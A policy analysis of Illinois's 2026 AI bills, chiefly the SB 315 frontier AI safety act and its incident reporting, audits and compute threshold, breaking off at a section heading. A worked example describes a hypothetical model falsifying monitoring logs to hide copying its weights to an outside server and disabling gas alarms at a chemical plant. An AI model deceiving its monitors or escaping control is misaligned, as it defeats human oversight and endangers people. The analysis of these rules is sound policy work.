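The version of SB 415 that the committee heard would have restricted facial recognition on school cameras. Senate Republican leader John Curran objected that this could make schools less safe. According to Schweikert, Curran said he would put security ahead of a visitor's privacy. He acknowledged that the technology might not be precise yet but expected it to improve.

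Villa replied that no child should face "invasive surveillance" or the misuse of sensitive data. She promised an amendment to clarify whether the rules covered teachers and visitors as well as students, and what schools should do about existing contracts and data. The committee's Republicans voted for the bill despite their concerns.

The *Illinois End of Session Report* describes the version that passed the Senate as limiting biometric systems to legitimate instructional purposes, as determined by the school district, and to identification or fraud prevention. A camera that looks for a banned visitor at the front door has an identification purpose but no instructional one, so Curran's objection would still apply if a system had to meet both conditions. Villa's side could answer that an imprecise system stops the wrong people today, however well it may work in five years.

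Martwick's SB 416 would require school boards to adopt policies that forbid teachers to use AI to score work requiring professional judgment. This is narrower than a ban on all AI grading, since it would clearly cover essays but probably not multiple-choice tests. Boards would also have to approve any AI model used with students or their work, and give schools a list of approved models at the start of each year.

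Martwick argued that AI would grade based on "implicit biases that are built into the systems". Teachers have biases too, but a student can ask a teacher to explain a grade. The bill's deadline for the policies was the 2026-27 school year. It did not pass in the spring, so lawmakers would have to change that date before using the text.

### How the package fared

The Senate passed all eight bills on May 21, and the House assigned the five that later stalled to its Executive Committee the same day.

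| Bill | Senate committee, May 13 | Senate, May 21 | House | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 | Unanimous | 52–5 | Unanimous, May 27 | Law, July 6 |
| SB 316 | Unanimous | Unanimous | No floor vote | Stopped in Executive Committee |
| SB 317 | Unanimous | 56–1 | No floor vote | Stopped in Executive Committee |
| SB 318 | Unanimous | Unanimous | Unanimous, May 31, with changes that the Senate accepted | Law, June 25 |
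| SB 340 | Party lines | 54–3 | No floor vote | Stopped in Executive Committee |
| SB 343 | 9–4 | 34–21 | 75–34, May 31, on the land measure | Law, August 7, without the rent rules |
| SB 415 | Unanimous | Unanimous | No floor vote | Stopped in Executive Committee |
| SB 416 | Unanimous | Unanimous | No floor vote | Stopped in Executive Committee |

### HB 4248: two majorities and no law

A House bill on surveillance pricing went further than any of the five stalled Senate bills. It won a majority in both chambers but did not become law.

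HB 4248 began in December 2025 as a bill requiring online sellers to tell customers when they used surveillance pricing and to offer them a standard price instead. Rep. Maura Hirschauer, a Batavia Democrat, took over as chief sponsor in February, and in May she turned it into a ban. The House passed it 78 to 19 on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4248*.

WAND TV (2026) reported that the Illinois Retail Merchants Association and the Illinois Manufacturers' Association helped craft the House version. Rep. Jeff Keicher, a Sycamore Republican, praised Hirschauer's aims but worried about disrupting lenders and insurers, which use personal data to judge risk. The House text exempted regulated financial companies and insurance pricing, as lenders had requested in April.

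Peters, whose SB 2255 had proposed a similar ban, became the Senate sponsor on May 31 and filed a complete replacement the same day. Both versions had the same basic ban but differed on several points that matter to retailers.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Random price differences between online customers | Allowed if they use no personal data | Banned |
| Insurers | Exempt if state pricing rules apply to them | Exempt unless they price by willingness to pay or hinder comparison shopping |
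| Who could sue | Attorney general | Attorney general, state's attorneys and people who suffered actual damage |
| Stated penalty | Up to $50,000 per violation | Remedies under the consumer fraud law |

The House version would let a grocery app show half its customers, chosen at random, a price of $4 for eggs and the other half $4.50. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 4248* (2026) would prohibit this test and let a customer who paid the higher price sue for the 50 cents. That is far less than the $5,000 minimum in the February version of SB 2255, but a class action could combine many customers' claims. The Senate text also requires a seller to show that one of the exceptions applies.

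The Senate passed its version on May 31 by 41 votes to 16. The House then needed 60 votes to concur, 18 fewer than the bill had received there nine days earlier, but it never held the vote. On July 1 the bill went back to the House Rules Committee.

Szalinski, Hytrek and Schweikert (2026), in *Glock ban, prescription drug board among measures that stall in final days*, reported without giving a reason that the Senate amendment got no House vote before adjournment. The late hour must have played some part, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the House kept working after midnight and concurred in other bills on June 1, including the budget and HB 5511, on children's online safety. HB 4248 would still have needed only a simple majority after midnight, though the new law would have started in June 2027 instead of January.

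The changes to the text may have mattered more. Retailers had helped write a bill that only the attorney general could enforce, but the new version allowed private lawsuits and banned random price tests. Alec Laird of the Retail Merchants Association had already told Hytrek that algorithmic pricing helps stores offer competitive prices. There is no published evidence that his group resisted the new version that night, though it would be natural for it to do so. House leaders seem unlikely to have opposed the bill, since Speaker Welch had become a co-sponsor on May 25.

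### Why bills with few opponents in the Senate stopped in the House

Senators cast only four votes against the five stalled bills, three on SB 340 and one on SB 317. The House Executive Committee held all five until the session ended. They never reached the House floor, so no roll call shows who opposed them there.

The best-documented reason is the calendar. The lobbying firm Government Strategies, in its *2026 End-Of-Session Recap* (2026), blamed "limited overlap" between the days when the House and Senate met, which gave members, staff and the governor's office fewer chances to negotiate. Mac Strategies Group's *Spring 2026* (2026) also listed "misaligned and end-loaded session schedules" as a possible reason so much of the work fell in the last weekend. The House received the package with ten days left and a $55.9 billion budget still to pass.

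But the House passed SB 315 and SB 318, which had left the Senate on the same day as the others. It did not have time to finish every bill, though that does not explain why it chose those two.

The House's own priorities explain part of that choice. Welch's working group on AI spent the spring on its own agenda, and its chair, Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, listed HB 5511, SB 315 and SB 318 as achievements at the end of the session, according to Illinois House Democrats (2026). She was also the House sponsor of SB 316 and SB 317, so those two bills had a well-placed supporter too. She may have had to choose which bills to push in the time available, though she has not said so publicly.

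NetChoice opposed SB 316 in writing on May 27, and CCIA still had objections to SB 340 after the Senate softened it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. This is consistent with the House passing what the industry could accept, but it does not explain why SB 317, SB 415 and SB 416 stalled. No comparable campaign against those three in the House has come to light. Government Strategies says that, across all subjects, some bills ran into political disagreements, while others faced opposition from interest groups or lacked support, but it doesn't match those reasons to particular AI bills.

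There was also friction between the two chambers. Hytrek described a "broader discord" that affected several measures, and gave insurance regulation as the example. The late rewriting of HB 4248 looks like another case. On the other AI bills, House members may have resented receiving a finished package from the Senate or wanted to write their own versions, but this is only a guess.

Fear of the federal government is a weaker explanation. Trump's December order threatened states that regulated AI, but the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, which was more exposed to that threat than bills about chat-window notices or essay grading.

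House leaders did not reject the aims of the stalled bills either. Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch's June release, *Welch, House Democrats Advance Major Reforms to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, acknowledged the "tragic consequences" of people turning to chatbots for companionship. Government Strategies called the unfinished AI proposals "works in progress" and said they were under active consideration until the last days of the session. All five could still pass before the General Assembly's term ended in January 2027, and the House could still concur in HB 4248.

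## The AI Safety Measures Act: what it requires and how far it reaches

The Senate passed SB 315 52–5 on May 21, the House followed 110–0 on May 27, and the legislature sent it to Governor Pritzker on June 26, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. When he signed it in Chicago on July 6, Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but that many of them were captive to special interests, Dougherty reported.

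OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the bill in May. Both already had to publish safety frameworks under California's law, so much of the Illinois act would add little to what they must do. The main exception is a yearly audit by an outside organization, which neither California nor New York requires. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen, the sponsor, argued for acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

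### Who has to comply

The act covers frontier developers, companies that train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small laboratory owned by a big corporation is a large developer.

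The text that the Illinois General Assembly sent to the governor sets the amount of property damage that makes a risk "catastrophic" at $1 billion. Some press reports gave that figure, but others gave $1 million, perhaps confusing it with the maximum fine for a first violation. The difference is important because a single ransomware attack can easily cost a company $1 million.

A risk also counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident. In either case, the harm has to come about in one of three ways:

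- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The act also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model.

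### What starts in 2027 and what starts in 2028

Reports also gave two different dates for when the duties begin, and each is correct for some of the duties. The act has no general starting date, and under Illinois law a bill that passes before June without one takes effect the following January 1. Two of the act's main requirements, the safety framework and the audit, have their own later date.

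| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly filing with the state, and a fee | Large developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must include risk assessments | January 1, 2027 |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers; large ones also need an anonymous channel | January 1, 2027 |
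| Published safety framework | Large developers | January 1, 2028 |
| Independent audit | Large developers | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes large, if later |

The framework works as it would have under SB 3312. A company sets its own standard for managing catastrophic risk, publishes it and has to follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, the company's use of outside testers, its response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

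The report on a new model is due by the day of its release. As in SB 3312, every frontier developer must list basic facts about the model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put this information in a system card, the document that leading developers already publish with a new model.

The staggered dates leave a small gap in 2027. The risk assessments summarized in a model report are those a company conducts "pursuant to" its framework, and Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028. A large developer could argue that it has nothing to summarize before then, but it would gain little because California already requires the same kind of summary.

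A developer does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. Instead, it must send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. A company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and these summaries may be the only information about it that the state receives.

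The yearly filing has attracted less attention than the audit, though it begins a year earlier. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without giving the agency its name, addresses, contacts and major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. A publicly traded company need only list owners of 50% or more, and most have no owner that large. The agency can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

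### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These deadlines are short but apply to few events. SB 315 keeps SB 3312's narrow definition of an incident. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt, though a model's deception of its developer can count without an injury.

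The definition is a poor match for the problems AI models have caused so far. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out California's law, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. If a model broke into a company's database without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer would have no duty to tell Illinois unless the damage was enormous.

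Like SB 3312, the act keeps incident reports out of public records and requires only anonymized yearly totals, the first by January 1, 2029.

The act protects "covered employees", those whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state, a federal authority or a manager. Nor may it use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also set up the kind of anonymous reporting channel that SB 3261 proposed.

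Other employees get some protection from a change to the state's general Whistleblower Act, which now bars retaliation against anyone who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. The new clause does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so an engineer who went to a newspaper might be able to claim its protection. But a drafting mistake could discourage people from coming forward. The exemption meant to keep whistleblowers' reports out of public records refers to reports under Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably correct this, though an employee deciding whether to contact the state might not want to rely on that.

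Only the attorney general can seek the main fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. They apply if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident, hire an auditor or follow its own framework. They also apply if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

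The act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves in place existing rights that SB 3444 would have removed. A family could still bring a negligence claim, and might use a company's published framework as evidence of what the company knew.

### When federal rules could replace the state's

A company may be able to comply with the act by following federal rules. The agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets the act's conditions, and a company can then declare that it will follow that federal standard. If the company then breaks the federal standard, it also violates Illinois law, so the attorney general could seek a fine.

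To qualify, the federal document must have incident reporting rules at least substantially equivalent to the state's and require comparable independent audits. No federal rule does this now. A purely voluntary federal testing program, or a law that only required companies to publish their safety plans, would not be enough.

California has a similar clause, but it covers only incident reports. Illinois offers companies relief from more of its law but requires more of them in return. Neither clause would matter if Congress expressly overrode state AI laws, or if a court struck down the Illinois act.

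The act makes the regulation of frontier models an "exclusive power and function of the State", so local governments cannot regulate them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as barring local regulation of AI, but the clause covers only frontier models. It would not stop Chicago from regulating a landlord's screening software, for example.

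### A developer with $600 million in revenue

Suppose a company earns $600 million in 2027, its first year above $500 million. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it on March 1, 2028.

The company becomes a large developer on January 1, 2028, and must have a published framework that day. On March 1 it publishes a report on the model with a summary of its risk tests. The audit requirement applies from March 31, 90 days after the company becomes a large developer. The company must also file its statement with the state.

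On Monday, April 3, an engineer notices that the model, while working on the company's own servers, has been sending false activity logs to the monitoring software. By noon on Wednesday, the safety team has concluded that the model was hiding attempts to copy its weights to an outside server. Nobody has been hurt, but the team believes the behavior shows a materially greater risk of the model escaping control and causing a disaster. This is a critical safety incident, and the company has until noon on Saturday to report it. The attorney general might argue that the deadline was earlier because the engineer saw the false logs on Monday.

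At 3 p.m. on Thursday the team learns that the model has switched off two gas alarms at a chemical plant, where a customer has been using it to run equipment. This incident is worse because people could die, so the company has until 3 p.m. on Friday to alert an authority that can act, such as the local fire department.

The company's report to the state only has to give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies and describe it in plain terms. The act doesn't require the company to withdraw the model, warn its other customers or tell the public. Under this act, the company could leave the model online and keep selling it unless it had promised in its framework to suspend a model after such a discovery.

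If the company said nothing and the state found out, the largest fine for a first violation would be $1 million, less than the roughly $1.6 million the company takes in each day. The company's managers would probably worry more about a lawsuit from the plant's workers or the loss of customers.

If the company had earned $400 million, it would still have to report the incident but would face no fine under the act for failing to report it. If the same events had happened in April 2027, it would have had to report them, but Illinois would not yet have required it to have a framework. If it had trained the model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, it would have had no duty to report, because the act only "encourages" developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

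### Illinois beside California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill set no specific safety standard and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and later amended it to match California's law more closely.

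| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 and January 2028 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
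| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general |

Illinois took its 72-hour deadline and its fines from New York and most of its definitions from California. A developer can use one framework for all three states, but it has to send its incident reports to three places and meet the shortest deadline.

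Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from these similarities. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the act as adding to "an emerging patchwork" of state laws, while Crowell & Moring treated the same three laws as, in effect, a national framework. Crowell's description is more accurate for the act's framework and model-report requirements, but the audit is the one large requirement that a company would not already have to meet elsewhere.

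### What the auditor checks

The act requires an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers the framework, the model reports and the rules on misleading statements. An auditor may need to look at test results to see whether a company did what it promised, but does not have to test the model. Several summaries make the audit sound more ambitious than it is. For example, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to audits "of frontier AI models".

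Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project has himself said that the audit checks whether a company followed its own plan, not whether its model is safe. The company in the earlier example, which tested for help with chemical weapons only in English, would pass as long as it had never promised to test in other languages. SB 3261 would have required plans capable of preventing unreasonable catastrophic risk, a standard an auditor could have used to identify a weak plan, but SB 315 dropped it.

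A compliance audit is still useful. Without one, the state would have only a company's word that it ran the tests it described, and few outsiders could tell if it had skipped some to meet a release date. The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. On that view, it makes sense to check whether companies keep their promises before the state tries to decide what those promises should be.

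TechNet objected that the act requires audits before anyone has agreed on standards for them. Under the act, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from accounting. Accountants developed such standards over decades, but nobody has a comparable set for frontier AI safety.

The audit's narrow scope partly answers TechNet's objection. Accountants already check whether companies follow their own stated procedures, for example on data security. An auditor can likewise check a promise to run a certain test before each release and to delay the release if the model scores above a certain level. But a promise to "take appropriate steps" gives an auditor almost nothing to check. SB 3261 would have required auditors to identify any part of a plan too vague to judge, but SB 315 does not. Companies therefore have some reason to write vague frameworks,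 and two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same one.

Other critics say the law favors large firms, which can more easily pay for lawyers and auditors. This objection is weak when applied to start-ups, because training a model with 10^26 operations takes a great deal of money, and even a company that does so is exempt from the framework and audit requirements, and from fines, until its revenue passes $500 million.

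The objection is stronger for a company that has just passed that mark. Such a company needs the same audit as Google, whose parent company had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025. It may also pay a similar fee, since each large developer owes a "pro rata share" of the state's costs and the act does not say whether the shares depend on revenue. A $1 million fine would be noticeable for a company with $600 million in revenue but trivial for Google. The legislature could have fixed both problems by tying the fees and fines to revenue.

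The state may see less of the audit than SB 3261 would have allowed. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe them where it can. SB 3261 would have let the attorney general read the full report on request, while SB 315 provides a copy "with redactions" on request. But the act exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

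### Who could do the audits

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. Few organizations have both auditing experience and the necessary technical knowledge.

Some of the most likely candidates already work inside the companies. In *Anthropic's Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company said it planned to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Some staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have such access. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

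These evaluators know the technology and the companies, but their existing work could give them conflicts of interest as auditors. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If METR did those assessments and then audited the framework, it would partly be checking its own work. The act requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest but forbids only financial ones. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so Goodfire could not audit Anthropic while that investment lasted, though it might be able to audit OpenAI.

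Large accounting firms know how to audit and could hire technical experts, but many also do business with AI developers. In 2025 Deloitte announced that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large commercial relationship like this would disqualify a firm.

METR's recent work also suggests how much the public might learn from an audit. METR spent part of October studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The company could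 give much the same reason under the Illinois act, which allows redactions to protect trade secrets.

California has passed a law to certify independent AI auditors, with a full registry due by January 1, 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Illinois will require its first audits a year earlier, so developers will have to choose auditors without the registry. Illinois has no licensing system of its own.

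### The models below the threshold

The computing threshold may become a bigger weakness than the audit. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably fewer, and public estimates had usually been too high.

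Illinois counts the operations used in later training as well as the original run, but this does not solve the problem. Anthropic's figure also includes both, according to a clarification by its cofounder Sam McCandlish, reported on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). By that count, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under the laws of Illinois, California or New York.

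A rough calculation shows how a very capable model can stay below the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and that the company trained them on about 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. That gives:

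6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 operations

Such a model would be about a quarter below the threshold and would cross it only if later training added another 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Nesov's inputs are guesses, but the result fits what Kaplan reported.

Anthropic itself would still have to comply if any of its models exceeded the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" implies that at least one did. It would need a framework and an audit, but only for those models. For the rest, it would not have to do any of the following:

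- publish a report at release or include the model in its framework;
- have an auditor check how it had assessed the model's risks;
- tell the state if the model deceived its monitors, or if someone died after a thief stole its weights;
- send the state summaries of the risks from using the model internally.

The ban on misleading statements and the special protections for covered employees who warn of catastrophic risk have the same gap, because the act defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. The general Whistleblower Act would still protect some of those employees.

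This may change little in the short term, since Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway. But the law was meant to make such practices compulsory. If Anthropic stopped publishing cards for its smaller models, or left an embarrassing test result out of one, Illinois could not use this act to fine it. A company that kept all its models below 10^26 would not be covered by the act, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models were.

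A developer might be able to escape the law by no longer training frontier models. Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, while California's definition covers anyone who has trained one or started to, as the National Law Review explains. A company that trained one very large model in 2026 and only smaller ones after that could argue in Illinois that it was no longer a frontier developer. A judge might well disagree, especially if the company still offered the large model, but California's wording avoids the argument.

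The gap is likely to grow. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warned that a fixed threshold would miss equally powerful models that needed less computing, and said that efficiency had often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in December 2026 with 10^26 in April 2028, three months after the Illinois audits begin. Nesov thinks developers found improvements worth about a factor of three in 2026 alone.

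Lowering the threshold is the simplest remedy. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations, saying it could raise costs for smaller developers and help better-funded ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article describes that cutoff as about one-hundredth of what leading models use. Kaplan's figures suggest that the difference is less than tenfold for most recent Claude models. Illinois could lower its threshold without much harm to small companies, because its revenue test would still exempt them from the framework, the audit and the fines.

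Legislators could add a second test. SB 3444 would have covered any model with a computing cost above $100 million, which might have caught some models that the operations count misses. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A test based on this loss would catch a capable model that needed little computing, but it would not measure what the model learned through reinforcement learning, including much of its skill in science and coding. A law could instead cover every advanced model from a company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. Companies would find this rule harder to avoid by training more efficiently, but it would also cover some harmless models.

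Outsiders should be able to check any new test. The public estimates that Kaplan corrected show how hard it is for outsiders to work out how much computing a company used. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, and whether a developer can tell before training begins. Illinois has no equivalent review. Its emergency agency can recommend changes to the act in its yearly report, but the first report is not due until January 1, 2029, a year after the audits start.

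## The stalled bills, new state steps and Washington, June to December 2026

Six other bills were still pending in the House while large AI developers prepared for their first duties under SB 315. Five came from the Senate's May package: SB 316 on companion chatbots, SB 317 on customer service chatbots, SB 340 on personal data, SB 415 on biometrics in schools and SB 416 on AI in grading. The sixth was HB 4248, the ban on surveillance pricing that the two chambers had passed in different versions. The legislature could still pass any of them in the veto session (the short autumn sitting for vetoes and unfinished bills) or in the first days of January.

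### Six bills in a crowded autumn

In June, Szalinski and colleagues expected lawmakers to discuss the stalled bills over the summer and possibly revive some in the veto session. The table shows the status of the six bills that summer.

| Bill | Last recorded position | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|
| HB 4248 | House Rules Committee, from July 1 | One House vote to accept the Senate's text |
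| SB 340 | House Rules Committee, from May 31 | Committee approval and a House floor vote |
| SB 416 | Last action May 31, probably the same move | Same as SB 340 |
| SB 316 and SB 317 | House Executive Committee, late June | Same as SB 340 |
| SB 415 | House Executive Committee, from May 21 | Same as SB 340 |

The *Illinois End of Session Report* of June 29 still placed SB 340 in the Executive Committee, but LegiScan's *IL SB0340* shows that it had returned to the Rules Committee a month earlier. LegiScan's *IL SB0416* (2026) also gives May 31 as the date of that bill's last action. Illinois General Assembly's *House Executive Committee* listed SB 316 and SB 317 in the Executive Committee in early June. The difference matters little in practice, because House leaders would have had to revive a bill from either committee.

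The House did not vote on SB 340 itself, but on May 25 it moved the bill closer to a hearing by voting 66 to 29 to suspend Rule 21, which normally requires advance notice of committee hearings. Rep. Abdelnasser Rashid took over as sponsor on May 28, and two more Republican senators signed on the next day. In early July the legislature still had six months of its term left, so it was premature then to label the bill "died in committee", as LegiScan now does.

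All these records date from the summer, so they do not cover the veto session, which other business dominated. On October 30, Miller (2026), in *Major issues vie for legislature's attention*, wrote about the Chicago Bears' threat to move to Indiana. Data centers were also on the agenda. By November 25, lawmakers had only three working days left in the calendar year, according to Crawford, Wheeler and Gorner (2026), in *State Week*. They used some of that time to pass the stadium bill, while the data center talks collapsed. There is no clear sign that any of the six bills advanced.

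Three days would have been enough to pass a bill with strong support. The House had read SB 340 once, on May 21, and needed to read it on two more days. HB 4248 needed only one vote. But House leaders would have had to put either bill ahead of negotiations that had already gone on for months.

### What ends in January

The 104th General Assembly's term runs until January 13, 2027, when the members elected in November take their seats. Any bill that has not passed both chambers in identical form by then dies. A sponsor in the new legislature can file the same text again, but it gets a new number and must go through committee and three readings in each chamber. The Senate's unanimous votes for SB 316, SB 415 and SB 416 and the two majorities for HB 4248 would not carry over.

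If a bill passes both chambers in the last days of the old term, the legislature can still send it to the governor after January 13, and he gets his usual 60 days to act.

Passing a bill in January rather than December also changes when it takes effect, which can cause problems. SB 340 has a starting date of January 1, 2027. If the House had passed it unchanged in December, it would have needed 71 votes under the three-fifths rule. In January it needs only 60, but the starting date will have passed, so the law would take effect as soon as the governor signed it. Companies would have no time to build systems for answering requests to delete data. The sponsors would probably want a later date, which would require another Senate vote.

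HB 4248, by contrast, appears to set no starting date. If the House had accepted the Senate's version in December, the ban would have begun on June 1, 2027. If the House accepts it in January, the ban will begin seven months later than that, on January 1, 2028.

The rent rules are further from becoming law than the six bills. SB 343 became law without them, so Sen. Graciela Guzmán would have to put them in another bill, even if she tried before the term ended.

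Turnover among legislators will also affect which bills are reintroduced. Rep. Jaime Andrade, one of the many co-sponsors of HB 4248 in the Illinois General Assembly record, lost his primary in March. Sponsors who return can improve their bills, for instance by clarifying whether SB 316 covers apps. They can also expect the same opponents, since NetChoice has no reason to drop its objections when a bill is reintroduced.

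### A law on children's social media

The House did pass one major bill on children and technology, HB 5511, the Children's Social Media Safety Act (called the Children's Online Safety Act in the *Illinois End of Session Report*). The House first passed it in April by 82 votes to 27. After the Senate amended it, both chambers approved the final version unanimously on June 1. Pritzker signed it on July 31. It had been one of his priorities for the spring, according to *Pritzker signs law regulating how social media platforms interact with children* (Carson, 2026).

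The law takes effect in 2028 and begins with the device. Suppose a mother sets up a phone for her 13-year-old son and enters his age. When he opens a social media app, the app learns from the operating system that he is a minor and has to change how it treats him:

- His feed can show posts from accounts he follows and material he has searched for or requested. The company may not choose posts by using his viewing history or data stored on the phone.
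- Videos on platforms that the law classes as addictive may not play automatically.
- The app may not send him notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m.
- By default, the app hides his precise location and limits transactions in digital currency.

He can still have an account, follow his friends and receive private messages, so the law is milder than the account ban in Rezin's SB 4046. Its nightly limit on notifications is stricter than the one in Ellman's SB 3977, which would have started at midnight and which parents could have lifted.

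Much depends on the age entered during setup. If the boy inherits his father's old phone with the adult settings still on, the phone will signal to the app that he is an adult. The law partly deals with this by applying the protections whenever a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor. A company might have such a reason if the boy gave his birthday or wrote about starting eighth grade. But the rule also gives companies an incentive to avoid learning their users' ages.

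The attorney general can seek fines of up to $2,500 per child for an unintentional violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. If a software error sent late-night notifications to 400 children, the platform could owe $1 million, as much as the largest fine for a first violation of SB 315.

HB 5511 does little about the subject of SB 316. It regulates feeds and notifications, with detailed rules from 2028 on when an app may notify a 15-year-old about a new video, but it does not cover what a chatbot company must do when a teenager mentions suicide. Unless the legislature acts, Illinois will have no specific rule requiring companion chatbots to refer such teenagers to a crisis line.

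### The First Amendment risk

At the signing, Pritzker called the rules "common sense protections" and argued that they "don't censor anyone". TechNet, the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, the Motion Picture Association and the American Civil Liberties Union all opposed the final version. Carson reported that industry lobbyists had told committees the bill would violate the First Amendment and could lead to lawsuits against the state. Reed (2026) reported in *Children social media law signed despite first amendment concerns* that the objections continued after the signing.

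Carson's report on the signing mentions no lawsuit against the new law. One could still come, since the law does not take effect until 2028 and trade groups often wait to sue until a few months before such laws start.

The outcome of a suit is hard to predict. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said a platform generally engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. But the court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do online. HB 5511's ban on using a minor's viewing history concerns this kind of feed. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left in place most of California's limits on personalized feeds for minors. That decision helps Illinois but does not bind courts there.

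The age checks raise a different problem, because they affect adults too. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law that required app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloaded an app. Illinois seems to require less, since a parent enters a child's age once and the child does not need permission for each app. The system should be easier to defend in court the more closely it resembles an ordinary parental control.

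### A fee on users and a tax on advertising

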